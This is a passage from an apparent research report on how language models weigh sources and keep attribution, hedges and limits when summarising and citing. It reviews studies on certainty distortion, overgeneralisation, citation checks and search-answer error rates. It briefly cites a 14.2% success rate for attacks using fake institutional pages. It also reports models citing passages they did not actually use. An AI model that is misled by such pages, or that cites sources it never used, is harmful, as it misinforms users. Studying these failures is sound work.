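One objection is that many of these tests reward the wrong habit. A model that learns to put government above newspapers and newspapers above everyone else will be wrong whenever an official is mistaken or self-interested, and it will dismiss people who know something the authorities don't. Schuster and colleagues largely agree. They describe the ranking they found without recommending it, and they write that no ranking is perfect for every context. They note that industries can influence the institutions that regulate them, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible about their own situation than official accounts are. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

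The objection is right about fixed rankings, and the search study adds a practical reason to avoid them. Attacks using a single page made to look like an institution's succeeded 14.2% of the time, and a model that trusts anything official-looking would be even easier to mislead.

A source's type is useful when a reader has no other evidence. If a civil registry and an anonymous account disagree about a stranger's date of birth, the registry is more likely to be right. But it would be a mistake to keep favoring the registry after learning more, for example that the claim is about the registry's own performance.

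A tester can check whether a model gives better-supported claims more weight by using pairs of conflicts between the same two sources, with a different source better placed to know in each. Suppose a company, Northfield, announces that it will close three warehouses, but a labour ministry official who has heard about the plans says five. The model should lean towards three, because Northfield decides how many close. In the second conflict, Northfield says that injuries in its warehouses fell by 20%, but the ministry's inspectors, who counted the injuries, found no change. Here the model should follow the ministry. A model that always sided with the company, or always with officials, would get only one of the two right.

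## Keeping attribution and uncertainty in a summary

A model can follow the right source and still write a summary that hides which source it followed. Three things can go missing, and versions of the warehouse claims show each. (The article states all its claims flatly, so the second row adds a "may".)

| What goes missing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The source | Northfield will close three warehouses, according to two people familiar with its plans. | Northfield will close three warehouses. |
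| The hedge | Northfield may close three warehouses, according to two people familiar with its plans. | Two people familiar with Northfield's plans say it will close three warehouses. |
| The limits of the finding | Armature says its robots cut picking errors by 40% in a university trial. | Armature says robots cut picking errors by 40%. |

The second and third rewrites still include the claim's source, so both would pass a check for phrases like "according to". The flat summary of the warehouse article left out the sources and, less obviously, some limits on the claims. It attributed a 40% cut to "robots" in general, though Armature was presumably talking only about its own.

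### Opinions that turn into facts

Hagar and colleagues tested their three tools on a task a reporter might give them. The 300 documents on the TikTok ban were 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. The five questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to point-by-point details of particular court cases. Each tool answered them using 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which allowed no more than 100. One of the researchers checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

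Twelve of the 40 answers contained something the documents didn't support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. NotebookLM had two such answers out of 15 and the other two tools had ten out of 25, so the difference could be chance. Errors also clustered, with about four in each of Gemini's unsupported answers.

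In most of the errors, the tools made confident remarks about a document's purpose or audience that had no basis in its text, or they stated somebody's opinion as fact. Few of the errors were inventions, such as made-up quotations. For example, a tool asserted as its own a worry that a news article had quoted. Sometimes a tool signalled that a claim was an opinion, with a phrase like "is seen as", but didn't say whose opinion it was. Hagar and colleagues don't count these cases separately, so the overall figure of 30% isn't a rate of lost attributions.

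Some details survive rewriting much better than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a short news story about a city renovating its libraries and had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash repeatedly pass on "the important parts", each time working only from its previous message. The city's name remained after 100 rewrites in every run. Hedges and attributed opinions had a half-life of one rewrite, and direct quotations lasted little longer. The figure for hedges is rough because the story had only two. Asking for the important parts also encourages a model to drop qualifications, but people ask for roughly the same thing when they want a summary.

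### Measuring how sure a rewrite sounds

Hedges are hard to count because people express uncertainty in so many ways. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), shortening the transcripts of Japanese medical videos mostly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A search for words like "may" would have missed most of that loss.

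Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared whole texts instead. If $c$ is how certain a text sounds, the change in one rewrite is

$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{original})$$

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which $\delta$ isn't zero, regardless of whether the claim is true. Upward distortion is the share that sound more certain than the original, and downward distortion is the share that sound less certain. If three rewrites out of ten sound more certain, two sound less certain and five sound the same, upward distortion is 30%, downward distortion is 20%, and the total is 50%.

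A model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) decides the direction of each change. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the two texts as Text A and Text B, with nothing to show which is the original, and picks one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It then compares them again in the opposite order, in case it favours whichever text comes first. If the two answers pick different texts, the pair counts as unchanged.

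To check the judge, 129 people compared texts from a set of 240 pairs. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings correlated better with the group's average (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34). The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for a group of people, but a rating from the judge or any one person is not very informative about a single sentence.

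Because agreement is weak, an excess of increases over decreases is better evidence than a high total number of changes. A judge that sometimes wrongly reports a change will raise the total, but unless it is biased in one direction, it will add about as many increases as decreases.

Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as *New York Times* news and the radiology sentences in plain words for patients. The table shows certainty distortion for each task.

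| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. Llama, the main exception, did both equally often on science and more often made claims less certain on radiology. In a typical change toward certainty, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and Qwen's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

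Claude and Gemini did worst on the news task, partly because they imitated science journalism. They opened with phrases like "Researchers have" and used verbs like "discovered". This wording attributes the claim but removes the doubt, so a summariser that learned only to name its sources could still overstate their findings.

Larger models weren't reliably better. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, fewer than Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than its smallest version. GPT-5.4 made 15.1% of sentences sound more certain and 31% sound less certain, so telling it to be more cautious would have addressed its less common error.

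Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they already believe. They found essentially no relationship between a model's view of a finding and how its rewrite changed the finding's stated certainty. Cutting words doesn't fully explain the results either, since the pattern remained when they compared texts of matching length.

In whole documents, a smaller share of claims changed in certainty, but the imbalance between increases and decreases was larger. In rewrites and summaries of 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Here the judge first had to match each claim to its counterpart in the new text, and nobody has checked the matching against human judgments.

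Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times. For the scientific sentences, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first round, but for the radiology sentences it kept growing. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain barely changed. Radiology reports have about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words as the scientific sentences, which may be why the models still had some to remove in later rounds. A system that stores notes and later summarises them could also make claims sound more certain than they did in the source.

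### Prompts and decoding settings

To reduce distortion, Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts one at a time, asking the model to preserve the meaning, add no unsupported content, and keep the text's level of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the last instruction made increases in certainty about as rare as decreases. Around 40% of rewrites still changed the level of certainty, so the instruction corrected the average shift better than it corrected individual sentences.

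The other simple remedy is to change how the model picks its words. A model normally samples at random from the likely next tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. At a temperature of zero, called greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims sound more certain. This suggests that the more certain wording is often the model's most likely output rather than a result of random sampling.

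Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found the reverse. The odds that a summary would contain an overly broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7, and they recommend zero for important work. But they measured how widely a conclusion applied, not how sure it sounded, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model in both studies. A developer who cares about both breadth and certainty would have to test for each.

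### "Possible pneumonia"

In medicine, dropping a hedge can change a patient's care, since a "possible" diagnosis may call for another scan and a definite one for treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents and used rules to extract 9,184 findings paired with the words that qualify them, such as "pneumonia" with "possible". They sorted these pairs into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, unresolved, and something to check for. Reviewers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of the pairs and judged 82% correct.

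Three models then wrote handover summaries for other clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. A "guarded" prompt told them to rely only on the source, add no diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table covers only the findings that appeared in the new text.

| Model and task | Same level of uncertainty, plain prompt | Same level, guarded prompt | Stated as definite, plain prompt | Stated as definite, guarded prompt |
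|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |

The guarded prompt helped every model, but it helped least with the patient versions, whose readers are least able to notice a missing "possible". The models also left out many findings. With the plain prompt, Claude's patient versions kept a third of the findings and stated about a third of those with the right level of uncertainty, or roughly one in nine overall. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the scoring matched medical terms or recognised equivalents and could miss a loose everyday paraphrase.

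When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the uncertainty of a finding, it was right 78% of the time. It mostly identified the differences in uncertainty but failed to convey them.

The models added doubt to only 1% to 2% of the findings they kept. But the test couldn't fully measure over-hedging, which means adding doubt to well-supported claims as well as to weak ones. The five levels don't include "certainly present", so the test couldn't detect a model turning a confirmed pneumonia into a possible one.

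### From one trial to everybody

Peters and Chin-Yee looked at the third kind of loss in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, written by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of three things:

- It described a whole category without saying how many. One summary called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, where the authors had reported only that two doses beat a placebo on blood sugar over 26 weeks.
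- It moved a result from the past tense to the present, so that coffee that "did not result in" extra heartbeats became coffee that "does not significantly increase" them.
- It turned a description into advice. "Supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" became a statement that doctors should consider the diet.

Some of the abstracts already had such conclusions, so the fair measure is how many more the summaries had. The table shows this difference for 100 medical abstracts, both when the model was simply asked for a summary and when it was also told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

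| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, and across the whole study it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Nobody knows why, though Peters and Chin-Yee guess that the effect is like people thinking of something more after being told not to. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters suggests that models generalise in the first place because the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Training that rewards such answers would teach a model to write more of them.

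Peters and Chin-Yee's definition is strict. It counts a change to the present tense as a generalisation, even though journalists often put results in the present tense and a large trial may well justify it. They checked only whether the original made each generalisation, not whether it was warranted. That seems the right standard for someone who asked for a summary, but a change of tense is a much smaller fault than inventing a recommendation.

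### How human writers compare

People do this too. Belem and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that media coverage exaggerates around 30% of scientific findings. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) looked at where such exaggeration starts by comparing 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories.

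A third of the university press releases exaggerated causal claims, according to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, and reporters mostly followed the release. When the release was accurate, 82% of the stories were too, and when it exaggerated, 81% of the stories did too. A model that faithfully summarised one of those exaggerated stories would repeat the exaggeration. Exaggerated releases did not appear to attract more coverage, according to Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*.

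Comparing that 30% with Gemini's 75% would be unfair to the models, because the human studies counted specific exaggerations, while Belem's judge counts any change in certainty, in either direction. Belem and colleagues give a better comparison in a footnote. They ran the same judge on news sentences people had written about the same scientific findings, and 23.9% differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. This still isn't a controlled test, because the human writers had more context and weren't following the same instructions.

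Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the model summaries as in the experts'. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with summaries from a university press office.

### What readers make of the wording

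These differences in wording matter only if readers notice them. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence research conclusions in three forms: a bare generalisation ("statins reduce…"), the past tense, and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek answered the same questions.

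Overall, the past tense made a conclusion seem narrower by about a third of a point, and hedging had nearly as large an effect. Laypeople responded less to the change of tense than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. The past tense slightly raised credibility, and hedging slightly lowered it.

The participants also chose what they thought was the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. 64% picked "this study suggests", and only 6% picked the bare generalisation, which ChatGPT-5 picked 52% of the time. Many participants disliked "might", and one objected that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". The favourite wording both names a source and hedges, so the result doesn't show whether participants preferred it for the source, the hedge or both. It does suggest that readers don't mind a few extra words if those words are informative.

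But hedging doesn't always make people more doubtful. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate their belief in various statements before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in confidence and detail. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident ones also shifted people's views but were less likely to reverse them. A writer who softens "will" to "probably will" to make readers more cautious may therefore make the claim more persuasive.

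In the same study, "detail" included citing sources as well as giving more facts and statistics. Naming a source may therefore make a claim more persuasive even when the source is poor. The words "Armature says" could have that effect on a reader who has never heard of Armature, which is a reason to say what Armature sells.

A summary can also look better after losing its evidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either original texts or versions that had passed through the full chain of rewrites. Readers rated the rewritten versions as more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from them. Asking users which summary they trust more would therefore be a poor way to judge which one handles evidence properly.

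### Three places to put the grade

A summariser can put the evidential grade in the sentence itself, in a label beside the claim, or in a separate note.

Wording in the sentence stays with the claim when somebody copies it into an email. It is also the only one of the three that Wu and Peters and their colleagues tested. It makes the summary longer, though, and a paragraph in which every sentence begins with "according to" is tiresome to read.

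A label is shorter and easy to scan, but readers have to know what it means, and Samet's army captains disagreed widely even about "fairly reliable". Readers will probably agree more on the meaning of a label that describes the source, such as "seller's claim", than on a level such as "moderate". That is a guess from how the labels work, and it would be worth testing directly with ordinary readers.

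A separate note has room for all five fields, including who measured what and who stands to gain. It suits a reader who is about to spend money on robots. But it only helps people who open it, and it can be separated from the text, as happens when US intelligence agencies strip the sourcing from reports before releasing them. Links to sources have the same weaknesses, and the linked page may not support the sentence.

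A summary can name the source in the sentence and put the details in a note. A reader shouldn't need the note to learn that the 40% comes from a company selling robots.

### Rewriting the flat summary

The flat summary of the warehouse article was 24 words long:

> Warehouse injuries fell 8% last year, Northfield will close three warehouses, and robots cut picking errors by 40% in a market worth $30 billion.

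A quick fix would be to add "may" to each claim, so that injuries may have fallen, Northfield may close warehouses and robots may cut errors. This costs very little and helps nobody. It casts doubt on the official count, which doesn't deserve it, and still leaves the reader unable to tell the count from the sales figure. A better version names the sources:

> Official figures show that warehouse injuries fell 8% last year. Two unnamed people say Northfield will close three warehouses, and Armature says its own robots cut picking errors by 40%. The article gives no source for its $30 billion estimate of the market.

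That is 42 words, or 18 more. Three of the added words ("official figures show") are for the injury count, four are for the leak, and four are for the sales figure. In the sales figure, "its own" shows Armature's interest and keeps readers from applying the claim to every robot on the market. The other seven words are for the market figure, the weakest claim in the article.

A tester can score such summaries by grade retention, the share of a summary's claims whose evidential grade a reader could recover from the summary alone. The flat summary and the version full of "may" both score zero out of four, and the new one scores four out of four. The measure ignores claims that the summary leaves out, so a summary that mentioned only the injury count would get full marks. A tester should therefore also record how many claims each summary keeps.

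For this article, leaving something out is a good option. Without its last sentence, the new summary is 29 words long, five more than the flat one, and a reader can still tell where all three remaining claims came from. A buyer might prefer to use the saved words to mention the university trial. That sentence would have to be "Armature says a university trial confirmed this", because without "Armature says" it would present the trial as fact when only the seller has described it.

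## Checking what a citation proves

A link to the source looks like a cheap alternative to naming it in the sentence. The answer stays short, and a reader who wonders where the 40% came from can click through and find out. Suppose a user who asks about warehouses gets this answer, with a link to the warehouse article after each claim:

> Warehouse injuries fell 8% last year (link). Northfield will close three warehouses (link). Robots cut picking errors by 40% (link). Warehouse robotics is a $30 billion market (link).

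A lenient check would give these citations full marks, though the answer hides as much as the flat summary did.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) proposed Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a rule that underlies much of today's citation checking. A sentence $s$ that cites a text $P$ passes when a typical reader would agree with the statement "According to $P$, $s$".

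The sentence also has to make sense in its context. "He was 25 years old" passes only if the earlier conversation makes clear that "he" is George Harrison and that the question was about his age when an album came out. Raters therefore decide whether they understand the answer before they see the document and apply the test. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the document at first was crucial, because raters who can see it may use it to fill gaps in the answer.

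Tianyu Gao and colleagues built two automatic scores on similar lines in a 2023 benchmark called ALCE:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations support}}{\text{all statements}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that help support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

On a lenient reading, the warehouse answer scores four out of four on both recall and precision. Removing the link after the market figure would lower recall to three out of four without changing precision. Adding a useless second link after the Northfield claim, such as one to the company's careers page, would lower precision to four out of five without changing recall.

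An answer can have high citation precision because it cites things that nobody needed to check. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations on the word "novel" and three on the title, which the user had already supplied, but none on "three months", the only thing the user asked about.

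### When the source is quoting somebody else

"According to the article, Northfield will close three warehouses" sounds acceptable, but the article relies on two unnamed people for that. The AIS guidelines for raters have no explicit rule for such claims. Several of their instructions bear on the problem, though:

- Raters should ignore whether the document is correct or trustworthy, which is a matter for a separate check.
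- They should fail an answer that is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context.
- They should ask whether the document's author would accept the answer as an accurate account, a standard taken from NPR's ethics handbook.

A rater who took the last two seriously could fail the Northfield claim. But one of the guidelines' own examples supports passing it. In that example, a news article describes how a convicted murderer, Nikko Jenkins, used a mirror to try to carve "666" into his forehead and got the numbers backwards. The article adds that, according to Omaha.com, Jenkins told his attorney about this by phone. The example summary leaves out Omaha.com and the phone call, and the guidelines mark it as fully supported. This is a weak precedent because the article also states the carving as fact in its own words, which the warehouse article never does for the closures.

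Here is how a lenient check, a stricter check and grade retention would score the warehouse answer. The stricter check fails a claim if the article's author would probably object to what the answer left out.

| Claim | Lenient check | Stricter check | Can a reader recover the grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injuries fell 8% | Pass | Pass | No, because the statistics office is missing |
| 2. Northfield will close three warehouses | Pass | Fail: an unconfirmed leak has become a fact | No, because the two unnamed people are missing |
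| 3. Robots cut picking errors by 40% | Pass | Fail: a seller's claim has become a fact about all robots | No, because Armature is missing |
| 4. Warehouse robotics is a $30 billion market | Pass | Pass | No, because the link hides the lack of a source |
| Total | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Grade retention is an illustrative measure with no established scoring rules, so the score of zero shows only what a support check can miss. A reader could find the grades by opening the article, but the measure counts only what the answer itself conveys.

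Claim 1 has also lost an attribution, and a rater could reasonably fail it. It passes here because few journalists would object to repeating an official count as fact. Claim 4 passes because the article states it flatly, though the link arguably makes it look better supported than it did in the article.

A judge that applied strict logic would fail claims 1, 2 and 3, because the article attributes each of them to a source. "Armature says its robots cut errors by 40%" doesn't imply that they did, and the same goes for the leak and even the official count. The judge would pass the market figure, which the article states without attribution, even though it has the weakest backing.

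A sentence that names its source, such as "Armature says its robots cut picking errors by 40%", passes the lenient test, the stricter one and the logical one. But the lenient test gives the model no extra credit for naming the source, which matters if developers use that test as a reward in training.

People apply the AIS rule fairly consistently. Rashkin and colleagues had five trained annotators judge each item, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four collections. Agreement was lowest on news summaries. Annotators also tended to be more lenient than the two experts who rechecked some items. For example, the annotators passed a summary in which Gary Johnson, manager of the English football club Cheltenham Town, asks his players to write out a pledge. In the article, Johnson wrote the pledge himself and asked them to sign it.

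The rule also favours copying. A program that only copied sentences from news articles passed 99.4% of the time, while highlights written by the articles' journalists passed 54.1% of the time. The journalists sometimes added facts that weren't in the article, such as a football club's place in the league. A low score can therefore mean that the writer used knowledge from outside the cited page.

### Whether the model used what it cited

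Citation support depends only on the claim and the cited text, while citation faithfulness also depends on how the model produced the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the claim and had a causal effect on it.

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training, then look for a document that contains the word and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. If the document says Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct and looks exactly like one from a model that read the document first.

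To look for this behaviour, the researchers used Command R+, a model the company Cohere designed for answering from retrieved documents. The model answered real user questions with five Wikipedia passages in its input. The researchers then took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They ran the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered passage for that phrase.

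| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These rates cover only the runs in which the new answer repeated the old phrase, which was 63% to 70% of them.

A phrase on its own doesn't support a claim, so the experiment is good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations partly by matching words. It is weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because the model might have drawn its answer from the right passage and then also cited the altered one. Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure comes from passages they had altered, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They tested one model from 2024 and acknowledge that others need testing.

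Support is enough for many purposes. If the warehouse article backs a sentence, a reader can rely on the article however the model produced the sentence. Faithfulness matters when the reader treats the citation as the claim's origin. Suppose a model learned the 40% figure from Armature's advertising during training, then cited a trade magazine that repeated it. The reader would wrongly think the model got the figure from the magazine.

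Faithfulness also matters when documents change. One of the conditions Wallat and colleagues propose suggests a simple test, in which a tester changes the relevant fact in the cited document and checks whether the model's answer changes too. If the tester changes 40% to 30% in the warehouse article and the model still answers 40% with a link to the article, the link is unfaithful and no longer correct.

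### Five judges, one set of answers

Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a model judge or a smaller program trained to decide whether one text implies another. The choice of judge can affect the results more than the choice of system being judged. Goo, Kim and colleagues (July 2026) gave the same cited answers to five judges in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, where "faithfulness" means what this report calls support. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge.

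Four open models produced the answers, using prompts from two systems for reviewing scientific papers and a bare prompt. The researchers tested the judges separately on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled.

| Judge | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
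| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Goo and colleagues conclude that the higher rates mostly reflect strict judges rejecting good citations. They are probably right about the direction, but the percentages in the table can't apply to the new answers. If DeBERTa-NLI had rejected three-quarters of the supported claims there, it would have flagged at least 75% of all the citations, but it flagged no more than about 18%. The labelled claims must have been much harder to judge than the ones the systems wrote, so a judge's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on other documents.

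The judges also flagged different citations. On 300 cited sentences, three of the judges agreed well about which citations were fine (0.90 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1) but poorly about which were not (0.27 to 0.30). One judge found support for 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. Two systems' rates are comparable only if the same judge scored both in the same way.

Goo and colleagues' remedy is to set the judge's threshold using human labels. The judge gives each citation a score for how likely it is to be supported. The tester collects $n$ citations that people have labelled unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score in position $k$ as the threshold:

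$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of bad citations the tester is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and $\alpha$ = 10%, $k$ is 90. Flagging everything at or below the 90th score will catch at least 90% of new unsupported citations on average, provided the new ones resemble the labelled ones.

That condition is hard to meet. The researchers first set the threshold using passages from elsewhere in the same paper, which are easy to reject. A threshold meant to catch 90% of those passages caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported in a harder collection. A claim that leaves out "Armature says" would probably be even harder to catch, since nearly every word of it appears in the article.

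Their system also tries to repair a flagged citation by finding another passage that supports the sentence. This can improve support but not faithfulness, because the model may never have used the new passage.

### Error rates in real products

The largest recent measurement concerns AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of some Google results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the cited pages.

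| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports it | 7.0% |

The last three labels together account for 11.0% of the claims. In one example, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

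Some of the 11% comes from how Xu and colleagues collected the sources, not from Google's errors. They didn't collect the text of social media posts and videos, which many overviews cite. If those sources supported every flagged claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather answers did badly because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Health answers did best, with 94.8% of claims supported.

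The headline rate also depends on what gets counted. Of the overviews that the researchers could check, 41.9% had no unsupported claims, so the same data would also support a headline rate of 58%, the share with at least one.

The study checked its judge, Grok, carefully, but the sample was small for the "clear" label, which covers most of the claims. Two people reviewed 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. One of the two errors was among the 20 "clear" verdicts, so the true error rate for that label could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The splitting step also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews, so nobody checked whether the pages supported those facts.

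None of the five labels covers lost attributions. The rules for splitting the text may even remove the evidence of them, because they require each claim to be about the world and not about the source. On a strict reading, "Armature says its robots cut picking errors by 40%" breaks that rule. If the splitter shortens it to "Armature's robots cut picking errors by 40%", the judge gets the same claim from an answer that kept the attribution as from one that dropped it. So the share of overviews that present a company's claim as a fact could be much higher or lower than 11%.

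*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, came closer to measuring that. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and serious problems with sourcing, including missing and misleading attributions, in 31%. These are shares of answers and Xu's 11% is a share of claims, so the two studies don't show that Google's overviews are more reliable than chatbots.

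In an earlier test, published in March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the article, its publisher, its date and its web address. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. The test measured whether they could find the source of a given passage, which is a more basic skill than citing a page that supports a claim.

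### Answers that hide a disagreement

A citation can support a claim that other documents in the same search contradict. Many support checks would miss the contradiction because they pass a claim if any document backs it. For example, if the warehouse article reports Armature's 40% figure and an independent test found 12%, an answer that states only the 40% figure and links to the article would pass.

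Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to catch this. A model splits the answer into claims and compares each claim with each document separately, marking the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The first measure, CS-C, is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. The second, CS-R, averages the share of contradicting documents over all the claims:

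$$\text{CS-R} = \text{average of } \frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

where $|D^+|$ is the number of documents that support a claim and $|D^-|$ is the number that contradict it. Lower is better on both. Suppose an answer makes two claims: that the robots cut errors by 40%, which two documents support and one contradicts, and that injuries fell 8%, which one document supports and none contradicts. One claim in two is disputed, so CS-C is 0.5. CS-R is the average of one-third and zero, or about 0.17.

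CS-R is vulnerable to repetition, as Schuster and colleagues found models to be. Adding nine documents that only reprint Armature's press release would lower the 40% claim's ratio from one-third to one-twelfth without adding any evidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat all documents as equally reliable.

With Gemini-3.5-Flash doing the comparisons, the method for detecting conflicts was right on 93.5% of 2,293 test cases. In a sample of its errors, more than half were due to problems with the test's labels.

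Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports on 100 topics where the supplied documents disagreed. The table shows the share of disputed claims (CS-C).

| Model | Plain request | Told to hedge and consider all sides | Also told to attribute and note conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

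Prompts may barely help, but the scoring may also penalize the kind of sentence the last prompt was meant to produce. "Armature reports 40%, but an independent test found 12%" is a good sentence, and as a single claim it counts as supported, because the method accepts documents that back only part of a claim. If the splitter turns it into two claims, each may have a document against it, and the sentence then scores as badly as one that omits the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened. The averages don't show how much of the result it explains, so a tester would have to read some of the reports to find out.

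Telling a model about the conflicts seems to help it answer questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 84.9% right with retrieved documents, 86.8% with a prompt to weigh the evidence, and 89.0% when it could revise its answer after seeing the detected conflicts. Three other models improved by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points over the first set-up. But a model can go wrong by counting documents. One correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages stated that chewing was illegal.

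### A small audit

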